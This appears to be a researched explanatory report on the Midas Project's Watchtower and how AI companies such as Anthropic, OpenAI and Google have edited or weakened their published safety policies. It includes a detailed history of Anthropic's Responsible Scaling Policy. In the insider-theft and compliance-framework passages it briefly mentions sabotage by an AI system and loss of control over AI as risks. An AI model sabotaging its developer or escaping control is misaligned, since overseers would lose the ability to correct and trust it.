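# The Midas Project's Watchtower: a log of changes to AI companies' safety policies

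## The Midas Project and how its Watchtower works

The Midas Project is a small US nonprofit that monitors AI companies. Its Watchtower is a public dashboard of changes to those companies' safety policies, and of product releases that appear to break them. Most of the policies began as public commitments that no law required, so a company could reword or delete them at any time and leave no trace of the older text on the page. A dated log of edits solves this problem if the people who keep it can tell changes in substance from changes in layout.

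### From campaigning to monitoring

Tyler Johnston, the executive director, founded the organisation in early 2024 after working at The Humane League, an animal-protection charity, and the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat. In its launch post, The Midas Project described how animal charities had threatened to expose individual food companies and got nearly all of those in the US to promise cage-free eggs. Johnston wanted to single out the least responsible AI companies in the same way and press them to catch up with the rest of their industry.

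The first target, in June 2024, was Cognition, a start-up valued at $2 billion that makes Devin, an AI agent that browses the web and writes and runs code by itself. Cognition had published no safety policy and had not answered the group's emails, so the campaign asked it to publish one based on risk evaluations. One commenter on the post thought the choice was odd because Cognition seemed to build on other companies' models, and the companies training those models posed the greater risks. Johnston largely agreed but said a new group had to start with a company "small enough that they can't afford to ignore this" and work up to larger ones. Another commenter complained that the group's website didn't name its staff or supporters. Johnston answered that contributors needed privacy and that a nonprofit's filings are public anyway, which was slightly awkward because he was about to demand disclosure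 from others.

The Midas Project has run on little money. Johnston once said it had about $50,000 in the bank and in pending grants, enough for roughly a year. The group states on its homepage that it relies on public donations and that most participants in its campaigns are unpaid volunteers. According to its donation page, *The Midas Project*, it does not accept direct contributions from the companies it monitors or their leaders. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*, described Johnston as the group's sole employee. Johnston had disclosed in the launch post a seat on the board of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems. That role is a reason to read the group's verdicts critically, though it does not affect whether two saved copies of a page differ.

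The Midas Project has since put monitoring first. Its homepage now opens with monitoring, investigation and reporting, and lists work such as *The OpenAI Files*, a collection of documented concerns about OpenAI's governance. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics (with Tyler Johnston)*, Johnston discussed why transparency matters so much while technical solutions to AI safety remain elusive. The group still campaigns, and promises that when it documents backtracking, it will press the company in public through employees, customers and allied organisations.

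In August 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed the Midas Project. According to The Decoder, the company demanded the group's communications with journalists and lawmakers. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) counted at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI that had received subpoenas as part of the company's court battle with Elon Musk, the OpenAI co-founder who started the rival company xAI. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the subpoenas were meant to preserve evidence for that case. OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were backing its critics. In a post quoted by Futurism, Kwon wrote that the Midas Project had "suddenly" formed around the time Musk sued, which raised "transparency questions". Johnston replied that the group was 19 months old, had never spoken with Musk or taken his money, and would have said so if anyone had asked.

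The nonprofits called the demands overly broad and a form of intimidation. A demand for correspondence with reporters does go well beyond a question about donors. Johnston later reported that news coverage of the case had led brokers to refuse his group insurance cover. The dispute was about the organisation and its possible backers, not any Watchtower entry.

### The promises that Watchtower follows

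The most important documents Watchtower tracks are safety frameworks, the published policies in which companies say which dangerous capabilities they test their models for and what they will do if they find them. A typical clause names a capability, such as substantial help in making a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company must have in place before it proceeds. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. Companies began publishing these policies in September 2023, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

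Much of the meaning of these policies depends on small qualifications. In its framework of early 2025, Meta promised to protect a dangerous model against theft only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Google made its adoption of some measures depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Working out what such a document commits a company to takes effort. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) used 65 weighted criteria to do this for twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*.

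The UK and South Korea announced the Seoul commitments at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, according to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. Sixteen companies signed at first and four more joined later. They promised governments that they would publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks", as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises it, by the next summit, in France in February 2025. They also promised to follow what they published, but nobody could fine a company that broke these promises.

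California's SB 53 changed that in January 2026 by requiring large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. It must also report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but requires incident reports within 72 hours and more detailed frameworks, according to METR's guide to the rules. The European Union's Code of Practice places comparable duties on the companies that sign it.

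People disagree about how much force this adds. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project's newsletter, compares the $1 million penalty with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation and concludes that it deters very little. Her deeper objection is that the company still writes the rule, so it can lower its own standard and then comply with the lower one. She reports that Dean Ball considers it a strength that the law largely avoids prescribing standards, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to fix the best ones. Gallagher partly agrees, but she would leave the technical standards to expert bodies under government supervision, not to the companies. Either way, an edit to a framework can now change what a company is legally required to do in California.

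### What Watchtower records

The dashboard covers changes to the major AI companies' safety policies and violations of those policies. It was online by July 2025. Gallagher links to five of its analyses. One is about a second, thinner framework that Anthropic wrote for SB 53, and another is about version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP. The other three examine the releases of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, an update to the Deep Think mode of Google's Gemini 3, and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1.

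Gallagher's summaries are the source for those five entries. The entries mostly compare a commitment with what the company did, give the company's explanation if it offered one, and include an argument about whether the explanation holds. For the Google entry, someone at the Midas Project questioned a spokesperson and followed up, so the work is partly ordinary reporting. Press coverage of an older find, Anthropic's removal of a set of 2023 commitments from its website, includes People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), which credits the Midas Project. Neither Gallagher's article nor the group's homepage explains how the group detects edits, how often it checks a page, or which changes it considers too small to record.

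The Midas Project also runs the Seoul Tracker, which grades the companies that signed the Seoul commitments on five components of their promise. Its report, announced on 19 February 2025, just after the deadline, found that most signatories, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the promise (The Midas Project, 2025). Johnston called the grades an opinionated take and asked readers not to rely on them too heavily. A company can get a bad grade for never publishing anything, or for publishing something vague and leaving it unchanged, and a log of changes would have no entries in either case.

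### How page monitoring works

Many organisations use some version of a simple technique to catch edits to web pages. A program saves timestamped copies of a page on a schedule. The interval between copies limits how precisely the monitor can date an edit; with weekly copies, it knows only the week in which the edit happened. An archive such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine can supply a copy that neither the monitor nor the company controls, which helps if the company disputes the older wording.

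The program then strips out the page's code and compares the words. A common method finds the longest series of words that both versions contain in the same order and marks everything else as deleted or added. The result is a redline, a copy that shows every deletion and addition since the last version. It tends to include irrelevant changes. A paragraph that has only moved down the page appears twice, once as a deletion and once as an addition, and a new menu or cookie banner is marked as new text.

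A person or a filter therefore has to discard layout changes. On 19 May 2026, ConductAtlas (2026), a separate service that tracks companies' terms and policies, detected that two social-media links had disappeared from a menu or footer on the safety policy page of ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice software. ConductAtlas rated the change low in severity and neutral in direction, and noted that nothing material in the policy had changed. Another monitor would discard such a trivial change, but publishing it with a rating at least lets readers check the rating. A ConductAtlas (2026) record of OpenAI's safety page from five days later includes a record number, the capture date and the page's address, with a side-by-side comparison for paying users.

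Judging meaning is harder. Take an invented sentence from an invented company's policy:

> We will not release a model above this threshold until outside experts have reviewed its safeguards.

In the next saved copy, the word "outside" is missing. The redline shows one deletion in sixteen words, and a filter that ignores very short edits would drop it. A person has to notice that the company's own staff could now carry out the review. The same person has to read the rest of the document, because if a glossary defines "experts" as people whom the company does not employ, the deletion changes nothing. Before calling the edit unannounced, the monitor also needs to look for a changelog, a blog post or a notice on another page. Only after these checks can the monitor publish the old and new wording, the dates of both copies and the reason the difference matters.

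This process misses much of what a watchdog would like to know. If a company promises a safety report and does not write it, there is no page to compare. A framework's text can stay the same while the company shortens the tests behind it or shrinks the team that runs them. The process also misses any edit that the company reverses between two visits, and a document that moves to a new address can look deleted until somebody finds it.

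### Unannounced changes, announced weakenings and breaches

Reports about AI companies dropping their promises often merge three kinds of event, which call for different evidence.

An unannounced change is an edit to a public page or policy made without a notice, changelog entry or redline, as when Anthropic deleted its 2023 commitments. Two dated copies of the text prove the edit. The claim that no notice existed is weaker because it rests on a search that found nothing. A deleted sentence also does not prove that the company has stopped doing what the sentence described.

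When a company announces that it is weakening a safety policy, it publishes the new text itself, so no monitor is needed to discover the change and the debate is about its merits. For example, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It had previously said that it would release no model above "medium risk", but under the new version, Fortune (2025) reported, it would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Experts disagreed about the policy, and several commended OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily. Other groups also track such changes. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause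 development at specified danger thresholds. The Midas Project did not make this finding, which covers what the commitments now require, regardless of what notice each company gave.

Comparing copies of the page can't reveal a breach, because the company's conduct departs from the policy while the text stays the same. The accuser has to show what the policy required and what the company did, often from the company's own safety report. The company can contest both, as OpenAI did over GPT-5.3-Codex.

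Under SB 53, a developer risks a penalty if it breaks its published framework, or if it materially changes the framework without publishing the new version and its reasons in time. A developer that openly weakens its framework and gives its justification complies with the law on that point. Edits to a company's other web pages mostly fall outside these rules, and an outside log may be the only record of their earlier wording.

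## Edits to company web pages and usage rules

Between January 2024 and November 2025, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI removed promises, restrictions or statements of purpose from their public documents. Press reports called several of these edits quiet, though the companies gave very different amounts of notice. The Midas Project found two of the edits.

### Anthropic's missing White House commitments

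In July 2023 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and a few other companies agreed to voluntary commitments the Biden administration had proposed. They promised to test their models' security with outsiders' help before release, protect sensitive AI data and develop watermarks for AI-generated content. They also promised to share information about managing AI risks and to research bias and discrimination.

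The promises had no fixed end date. In the September 2023 version of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, companies intended them to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". President Trump's January 2025 repeal of Biden's executive order on AI therefore did not release companies from their promises. It is arguable whether a law such as SB 53 would, since it covers severe risks but not watermarks or bias.

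Anthropic had gathered its promises on a single page, which detailed 72 made over the previous sixteen months, according to MLex's *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*. Anthropic first called the page "Tracking Voluntary Commitments", later renamed it the "Transparency Hub", and described the project as "raising the bar on transparency". A deletion matters more on a page like this than on most others because people go there to see what the company has promised.

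Around the end of February 2025, the July 2023 commitments disappeared from Anthropic's page, and nothing replaced them. The Midas Project reported this in a series of posts on X, which People of Color in Tech covered on 6 March. According to the posts, the deleted text included promises to share information and research bias, while a separate set of commitments against AI-generated sexual abuse images remained. Nobody has pointed to a notice from Anthropic about the removal.

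Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in the same thread that this "isn't a change in substance", that it had caused some confusion and that the company was working on a fix. He added that Anthropic continued to follow the White House commitments.

Clark did not dispute the deletion but denied that Anthropic's policy had changed. People of Color in Tech reported no instance of the company breaking one of the deleted promises. It took his reply to mean that the removal was unintentional, which goes further than the words it quoted. The removal may have been a mistake made during a redesign, since Anthropic had also renamed the page. It could also have been a deliberate choice that the company regretted once people noticed, because Trump had just ordered federal agencies to promote AI "free from ideological bias" and the deleted text included research on discrimination. But Anthropic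 kept its commitments on sexual abuse images, which also came from Biden's White House, and a company purging the previous president's projects would probably have removed those too. This makes a mistake somewhat more likely, but it is weak evidence about anyone's motives.

Anthropic put the commitments back. They are fourth in a list of eight in a copy of the page that Anthropic (2025) dated 28 August 2025. An earlier copy from Anthropic (2024) also includes them and gives 19 November 2024 as the date of its last update. But that copy describes the Anthropic Economic Index, a study of AI's effects on work that the company launched in February 2025, so someone edited the page later without changing the date. The copy may come from shortly before the deletion or from after the commitments were restored, so they could have been missing for days or months. A monitor that relied on "last updated"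 dates would have missed at least one edit here.

The repair was also fairly minimal. Each part of the page ends with a line listing the commitments it relates to, such as the Seoul commitments or a G7 code of conduct, but in both copies none of these lines includes the July 2023 commitments. Readers can learn that Anthropic made those commitments but have to work out which of its practices are supposed to fulfil them.

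By July 2026 Anthropic (2026) was offering archived versions of the page, one for each half-year since January 2025. This is an improvement because critics can now check older wording without having saved it themselves. But one copy every six months would still miss a deletion that lasted a few weeks, which may be what happened in this case.

The archived copies also show a change that affects users more directly. In the earliest copy, Anthropic promised not to train its models by default on anything that users, including free users, submitted. On the July 2026 page, customers who object to such training can opt out in their settings. The change weakened privacy protections, but it was not secret, since Anthropic had announced new terms on such training to its users in August 2025.

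### Google's description of its responsible AI team

The Midas Project also found that in early 2025 Google removed the words "marginalized communities", "underrepresented groups", "diverse" and "equity" from the web page of its Responsible AI and Human Centred Technology team, which researches safety, bias and ways of explaining what AI systems do. Greenberg's *Google Scraps DEI Language from Responsible AI Page* credited the Midas Project with the discovery and reported that Google had replaced some phrases with vaguer ones such as "varied". The group had already reported similar edits to the page of Google's Startups Founders Fund, according to Digital Watch's *Google revises AI team's mission statement, removing equity focus*.

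Both articles described the edit as quiet or silent, but Google had announced in February that it would end its diversity hiring targets, so the direction of the change can't have surprised many people. The old wording described a team's outlook and didn't commit Google to any test, safeguard or limit on its products. The edit would matter more if the team had also stopped studying how AI systems treat minorities.

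Press coverage credits the Midas Project itself with finding the edits at Anthropic and Google. Gallagher does not mention these or any of the other edits below in her account of Watchtower, and none of the 2025 events in the entries she links to is an edit to an existing web page.

### OpenAI's ban on military use

OpenAI rewrote its usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with ChatGPT and the company's other products, on 10 January 2024, soon after The Midas Project formed. The old version banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" among the examples. Under the new version, customers could not "use our service to harm yourself or others". It gave "develop or use weapons" as an example but omitted the words "military and warfare".

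Two days later, a journalist's investigation in The Intercept, *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024), revealed the change. Palazzolo's *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* confirmed that the edit had mostly gone unnoticed until then. The Decoder published screenshots of both versions so readers could compare the wording.

OpenAI had told readers that it had changed the page. According to Gadget Blog's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology*, the changelog gave the purpose of the update as "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance". The Intercept called the removal unannounced. Both descriptions are accurate, because OpenAI disclosed the rewrite but did not mention removing the ban. The edit was announced if any changelog entry counts as notice, but it was quiet by the more useful test of whether someone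 who read only the notice would learn what the company had removed.

OpenAI's explanation developed over several days. Spokesperson Niko Felix first told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply, now that ordinary users could build their own versions of ChatGPT. He wrote that "Don't harm others" was broad but easy to grasp. He declined to say whether the new rule covered all military use, but repeated that nobody, including the military, could use the technology to develop weapons, injure people or destroy property.

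In a later email, Felix added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work. The company was already helping DARPA, the US military's research agency, create tools to secure open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on. A spokesperson told Army Technology that it had not been clear whether the word "military" in the old rule barred such projects. This is a reasonable argument for rewriting the rule, but it is also an admission that the edit was meant to permit work the old wording might have prohibited, not only to improve readability.

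Critics thought the new wording permitted much more than cybersecurity. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits who had written a paper with OpenAI researchers on such risks, said the old policy clearly ruled out military use while the new one emphasised flexibility and compliance with the law. She pointed out that developing weapons is often legal, and that language models are too inaccurate and biased to use safely in war. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, suggested that OpenAI could now support military operations as long as it avoided weapons in a narrow sense. She considered that distinction disingenuous because command and control systems are part of how an army uses a weapon.

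The practical effect of the change is uncertain. The Intercept had reported a year earlier that OpenAI would not say whether it would enforce the ban. Its review of custom chatbots on OpenAI's platform also suggested that US military personnel were already using the technology to speed up paperwork. OpenAI may have deleted a rule that it was not strictly applying. Even so, after 10 January critics could no longer cite the rule against a defence contract.

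### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google made a similar change a year later with more publicity. Its AI principles, first published in 2018, listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. On 4 February 2025, Google published new principles that replaced the list with promises of human oversight, due diligence and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

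Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, published a blog post about the principles on the same day. They argued that democracies should lead AI development, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security. The post did not draw attention to the missing list, so reporters at Bloomberg and elsewhere had to compare the versions themselves.

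Someone who read only the post would have known that the principles were new and could have guessed the direction of the change, but would not have learned that Google had dropped a specific pledge. Google still gave more notice than OpenAI had in its changelog, and it offered a political argument that opponents could answer. The new text leaves Google much more room for judgement. A critic could have tested a weapons contract against the old list by asking what the product was for, whereas whether Google has done "due diligence" depends heavily on how the company assesses its own work.

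### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the April 2025 update to its Preparedness Framework with a list of the main changes, and Fortune reported on it the next day. The disputed clause allows OpenAI to loosen its requirements in response to a rival's release, under conditions that include publicly acknowledging the change. The framework also no longer includes a pre-release assessment of a model's ability to persuade or manipulate people. OpenAI said it would handle that risk through its usage rules and by monitoring how people used its products.

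The experts had reason to praise OpenAI for publishing the update, since no law then required it to have a framework at all, but the company still retreated from its earlier commitments.

OpenAI may also have made an unannounced change as part of this announced update. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, OpenAI removed a provision from the framework without noting it in the changelog. This appears to be the change that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, complained about at the time. He said OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned versions of its models, which are trained further for a particular purpose, and had left this off its list of changes. Longterm Wiki is a weak source on its own, but the claim is easy to check because both versions of the framework are public. If the claim is right, readers would need a full redline to find the change because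 OpenAI's own list omits it.

### One word in a tax filing

The smallest of these edits was in a tax form, where a page monitor would have missed it. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed that OpenAI had changed its mission statement in the form for 2024, which it released in November 2025. OpenAI used to say that it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The new version omits "safely", among other changes.

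Ebrahim linked the new wording to OpenAI's change from a nonprofit into a more profit-focused business, and considered it newsworthy because people were suing the company over the safety of its products. The timing fits his interpretation but does not prove it. A mission statement in a tax form is also a poor guide to what a company tests, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still applied. The case does show that deleting one word can attract attention if it is the word people care about most, and that someone has to read the documents web monitors don't cover.

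The table sets out how much notice each company gave and how it responded.

| Edit | Notice given | First finder | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's military-use ban, 10 January 2024 | Changelog entry about clarity, with no mention of the ban | The Intercept | Wanted clearer rules and room for some national security work |
| Google's weapons and surveillance pledge, 4 February 2025 | Blog post the same day | Bloomberg and other news outlets | Argued that democracies should lead in AI and work together on national security |
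| Anthropic's White House commitments, around the end of February 2025 | None known | The Midas Project | Denied a change in substance and restored the entry by 28 August 2025 |
| Google's responsible AI team page, early 2025 | None known for the page | The Midas Project | None known |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Open publication with a list of changes, allegedly incomplete | OpenAI announced it | Set conditions for loosening its requirements |
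| OpenAI's mission statement, tax form released November 2025 | None known | Ebrahim | None known |

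## Successive versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its RSP in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. Critics mostly objected to individual edits. Reading the versions in order also shows which promises Anthropic loosened more than once and what it offered in their place.

Until 2026, the policy committed Anthropic to particular safeguards if its models reached particular capabilities. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. ASL-2 was the baseline for every model. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), ASL-3 applied once a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It required stronger defences against misuse and against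 theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without any safeguards.

If Anthropic could not show through testing that a model was safely below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed that threshold. If the safeguards were not ready, it would use temporary measures, and if those failed, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause training equally or more capable models until its security was good enough.

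### The first rewrite

When Anthropic issued version 2.0 in October 2024, it also reviewed how well it had followed version 1.0. According to Anthropic (2026), it had finished its latest tests three days after a three-month deadline, and some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one field, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the deadline to six months, because rushing made the tests worse, and replaced the fixed margin with informal forecasts, because the science could not support precise ones.

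These reasons are plausible, and Anthropic volunteered the list of lapses. But in later versions the company again finds a requirement hard to meet, explains why it was badly designed, and replaces it with one that leaves more to its own judgement.

Version 2.0 also widened an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic had originally reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From version 2.0, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world by doing so. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act.

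### The promise to define ASL-4

In the 2023 policy, Anthropic compared its task to "building the airplane while flying it", because nobody had yet built the systems the higher safety levels were meant for. The policy defined ASL-2 and ASL-3, and Anthropic said it would "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". The idea was that a company should know what the next level of danger looks like before it has a model that might be close to that level.

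On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. The same day, the journalist Garrison Lovely reported that the company still had not publicly defined ASL-4. A spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to version 2.0, which had changed what the levels meant.

Anthropic later added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. The policy named two: substantial help to a state's weapons programme, and a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. But Anthropic had not yet specified the safeguards that the weapons threshold would require, and promised more information in a future update. Lovely also noted that "warning sign evaluations", tests to show that a model was getting close to the next level, were part of the original commitment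 and were still missing.

Lovely corrected his article on one point. Anthropic's version history page did not highlight the dropped promise, but a redline linked from that page discussed it.

Anthropic gave somewhat better notice than this correction suggests. In the changelog for version 2.1, dated 31 March 2025, it wrote that it had "decided not to maintain a commitment" to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. It explained that dangerous capabilities do not naturally come in discrete levels, so it would reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic recorded this withdrawal five months after version 2.0, which fits poorly with the spokesperson's answer.

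A company that withdraws a promise in a dated changelog and gives a reason has announced the change. A redline alone would also be enough, because anyone who opens it can see the deletion. But on its history page, Anthropic described version 2.1 as "minor updates" and mentioned the new promise to reconsider thresholds without the old one it replaced. Someone who read only that summary would have thought that Anthropic had just added a commitment. Someone keeping a log could have published the fuller changelog entry in April, giving critics seven weeks to object before the release of Claude Opus 4.

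### Insider theft and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic made another disputed change on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release. Version 2.2 still listed "internal employees" among the people whom ASL-3 security had to stop from stealing model weights, but Anthropic rewrote the footnote to those words.

In the old footnote, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It later revised the footnote to promise protection against "basic insider risk" and exclude all sophisticated insiders, whom it defined as anyone who had lasting access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. An employee could therefore fall outside the standard without having unusual skill or current access.

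Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, criticised the change the day after the release. He pointed out that outsiders did not know how many employees the exclusion covered, and suspected it could include a large share of the technical staff. ASL-3 still required Anthropic to stop organised cybercriminals, and he doubted it could do so without meeting the original standard, because such groups often break in by taking over an employee's account.

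Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. It said novices making weapons would be a danger if many people could use an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a trick for bypassing the safeguards than through theft. For the threshold at which a model could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher, it said the main danger was sabotage by the AI system itself. Greenblatt had some sympathy with the weapons argument but rejected the research argument, because a less careful developer could use a stolen model of that kind to speed up its own work. Only the weapons argument applied to Claude Opus 4. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that even the newer Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold, though it found this increasingly hard to establish.

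Greenblatt also suspected that Anthropic had lowered the standard because it could not meet the old one, and so might briefly have broken its own policy. He listed innocent explanations too, such as temporary measures that met the higher standard but were too burdensome to keep. No public evidence settles the matter, but Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the RSP at Anthropic, recalled in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that staff had disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it required protection against sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others assumed a lower standard, which he thought Anthropic probably met. If he is right, version 2.2 resolved the disagreement in favour of the standard Anthropic could meet.

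One reply to Greenblatt was that a company often understands a risk better as the decision approaches, so a late revision can be honest. He answered that people outside the company need time to comment before a policy applies, and that weakening it at the last moment denies them that time. He still thanked Anthropic for keeping a public tracker of its revisions and explaining them, and thought most other companies had worse policies. His criticism depended on that tracker, from which he quoted both the change and the reason for it.

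In July 2025, the Midas Project published its own critique, by Jack Kelly, which argued that Anthropic had set its thresholds too high, weakened the policy at the last minute and used unclear language. Lovely and Greenblatt had disputed the May changes two months earlier, so the Midas Project was not the first to find them.

The policy's most demanding threshold, for AI systems that speed up AI development, is the easiest one to use in assessing the charge about high thresholds. Anthropic estimated that effective training compute, a measure that combines computing power with better methods, had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. A model would cross the threshold if it led to two years of such growth in one year, or roughly a thousandfold increase (35 × 35). Until then, ASL-3 security could be enough even for a model that made AI research several times faster. The gap between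 the two levels was very wide, though Anthropic could reply that it wanted to reserve its strictest safeguards for the gravest danger.

### A second framework for California

In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document to comply with the law. It covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control over them, and describes how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic said the RSP would remain a voluntary policy and could go beyond the law or differ from it.

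The Midas Project considers the new framework "significantly thinner" than the RSP. Gallagher argues that it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them, leaving Anthropic's detailed promises voluntary and its enforceable ones vague. She adds that an auditor would probably find Anthropic compliant because the company designed the framework to be easy to pass. The compliance framework covers some risks more fully than the RSP, which never had a formal threshold for cyberattacks, but her objection is to what it requires Anthropic to do once it finds a risk.

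When Anthropic published the framework, it praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not abandon their transparency practices "quietly later". About two months after that, it openly abandoned the central promise of the RSP, a document it had kept separate from its legal obligations.

### Version 3.0 and the promise to pause

Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions opened by describing the RSP as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The new version separates measures that Anthropic will take whatever its rivals do, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections, from recommendations for the whole industry that it does not promise to follow alone. The recommendations now include protecting model weights against theft by states.

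In exchange, Anthropic promised a Frontier Safety Roadmap with public but non-binding safety goals, and Risk Reports every three to six months. The reports must assess the overall danger from the company's models, including some it uses only internally, and explain why the company considers the risks justified.

The company's main argument is about competition. Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". According to the policy itself, if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

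Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, emphasizes design flaws more. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to secure the model weights against state-backed attackers by then without drastically slowing development, perhaps pausing for years. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore badly damage the company, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result.

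Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would have alarmed others enough to make them act. Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could not show that the risk was low. Nine months later, after work that included a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects companies to spend a long time unable to show that the risk is either low or high, and a developer that paused during that time would seem to be raising a false alarm.

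His account of the pressure is a good reason to remove a rule that penalises honest findings, but it is also evidence for the critics' view that a company should not be the judge of its own thresholds. Under Version 3.0, Anthropic has less to lose by admitting danger, but it also has to do much less after admitting it.

Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but became more favourable as they studied it. They prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that Anthropic would not keep, value the Risk Reports, and note that the company did not lower any existing safeguard. They had never thought a pause was likely. But they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because a report that admits high risk will not attract the scrutiny that a broken promise would have. They also point out that Anthropic still largely assesses itself,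 and that, given its own argument about competition, it should push harder for regulation.

Other critics focused on trust. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the first part of a two-part response, examines how far Anthropic had broken its promises or benefited from people who relied on them. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees describing the RSP as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. According to the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, by then the institute's chief AI scientist, thought the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing.

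Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had included the exception about competitors, though he accepts that the company is responsible for the impression of a binding promise. This concession seems right, because the promise was in the first sentence of the summary and the exception was in a footnote.

People could learn that the promise was gone without a page monitor, but a monitor could still help with the details. Anthropic's changelog describes version 3.0, the largest revision, only as a comprehensive rewrite and links to the announcement, whereas its entry for version 2.0 lists eleven changes, most of them with reasons. Williams and Freund found that the policy no longer listed radiological and nuclear weapons among its risk categories and did not explain why.

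### Revisions after version 3.0

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026, and some of the edits strengthened it. Version 3.2, for example, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on policy changes, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July 2026, if it has a clear lead over competitors, it will hold back a "highly capable" model until it can make a strong case for safety. It will also delay if all the competitors with such models have strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker. These commitments appear in an appendix, along with a statement that the company would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

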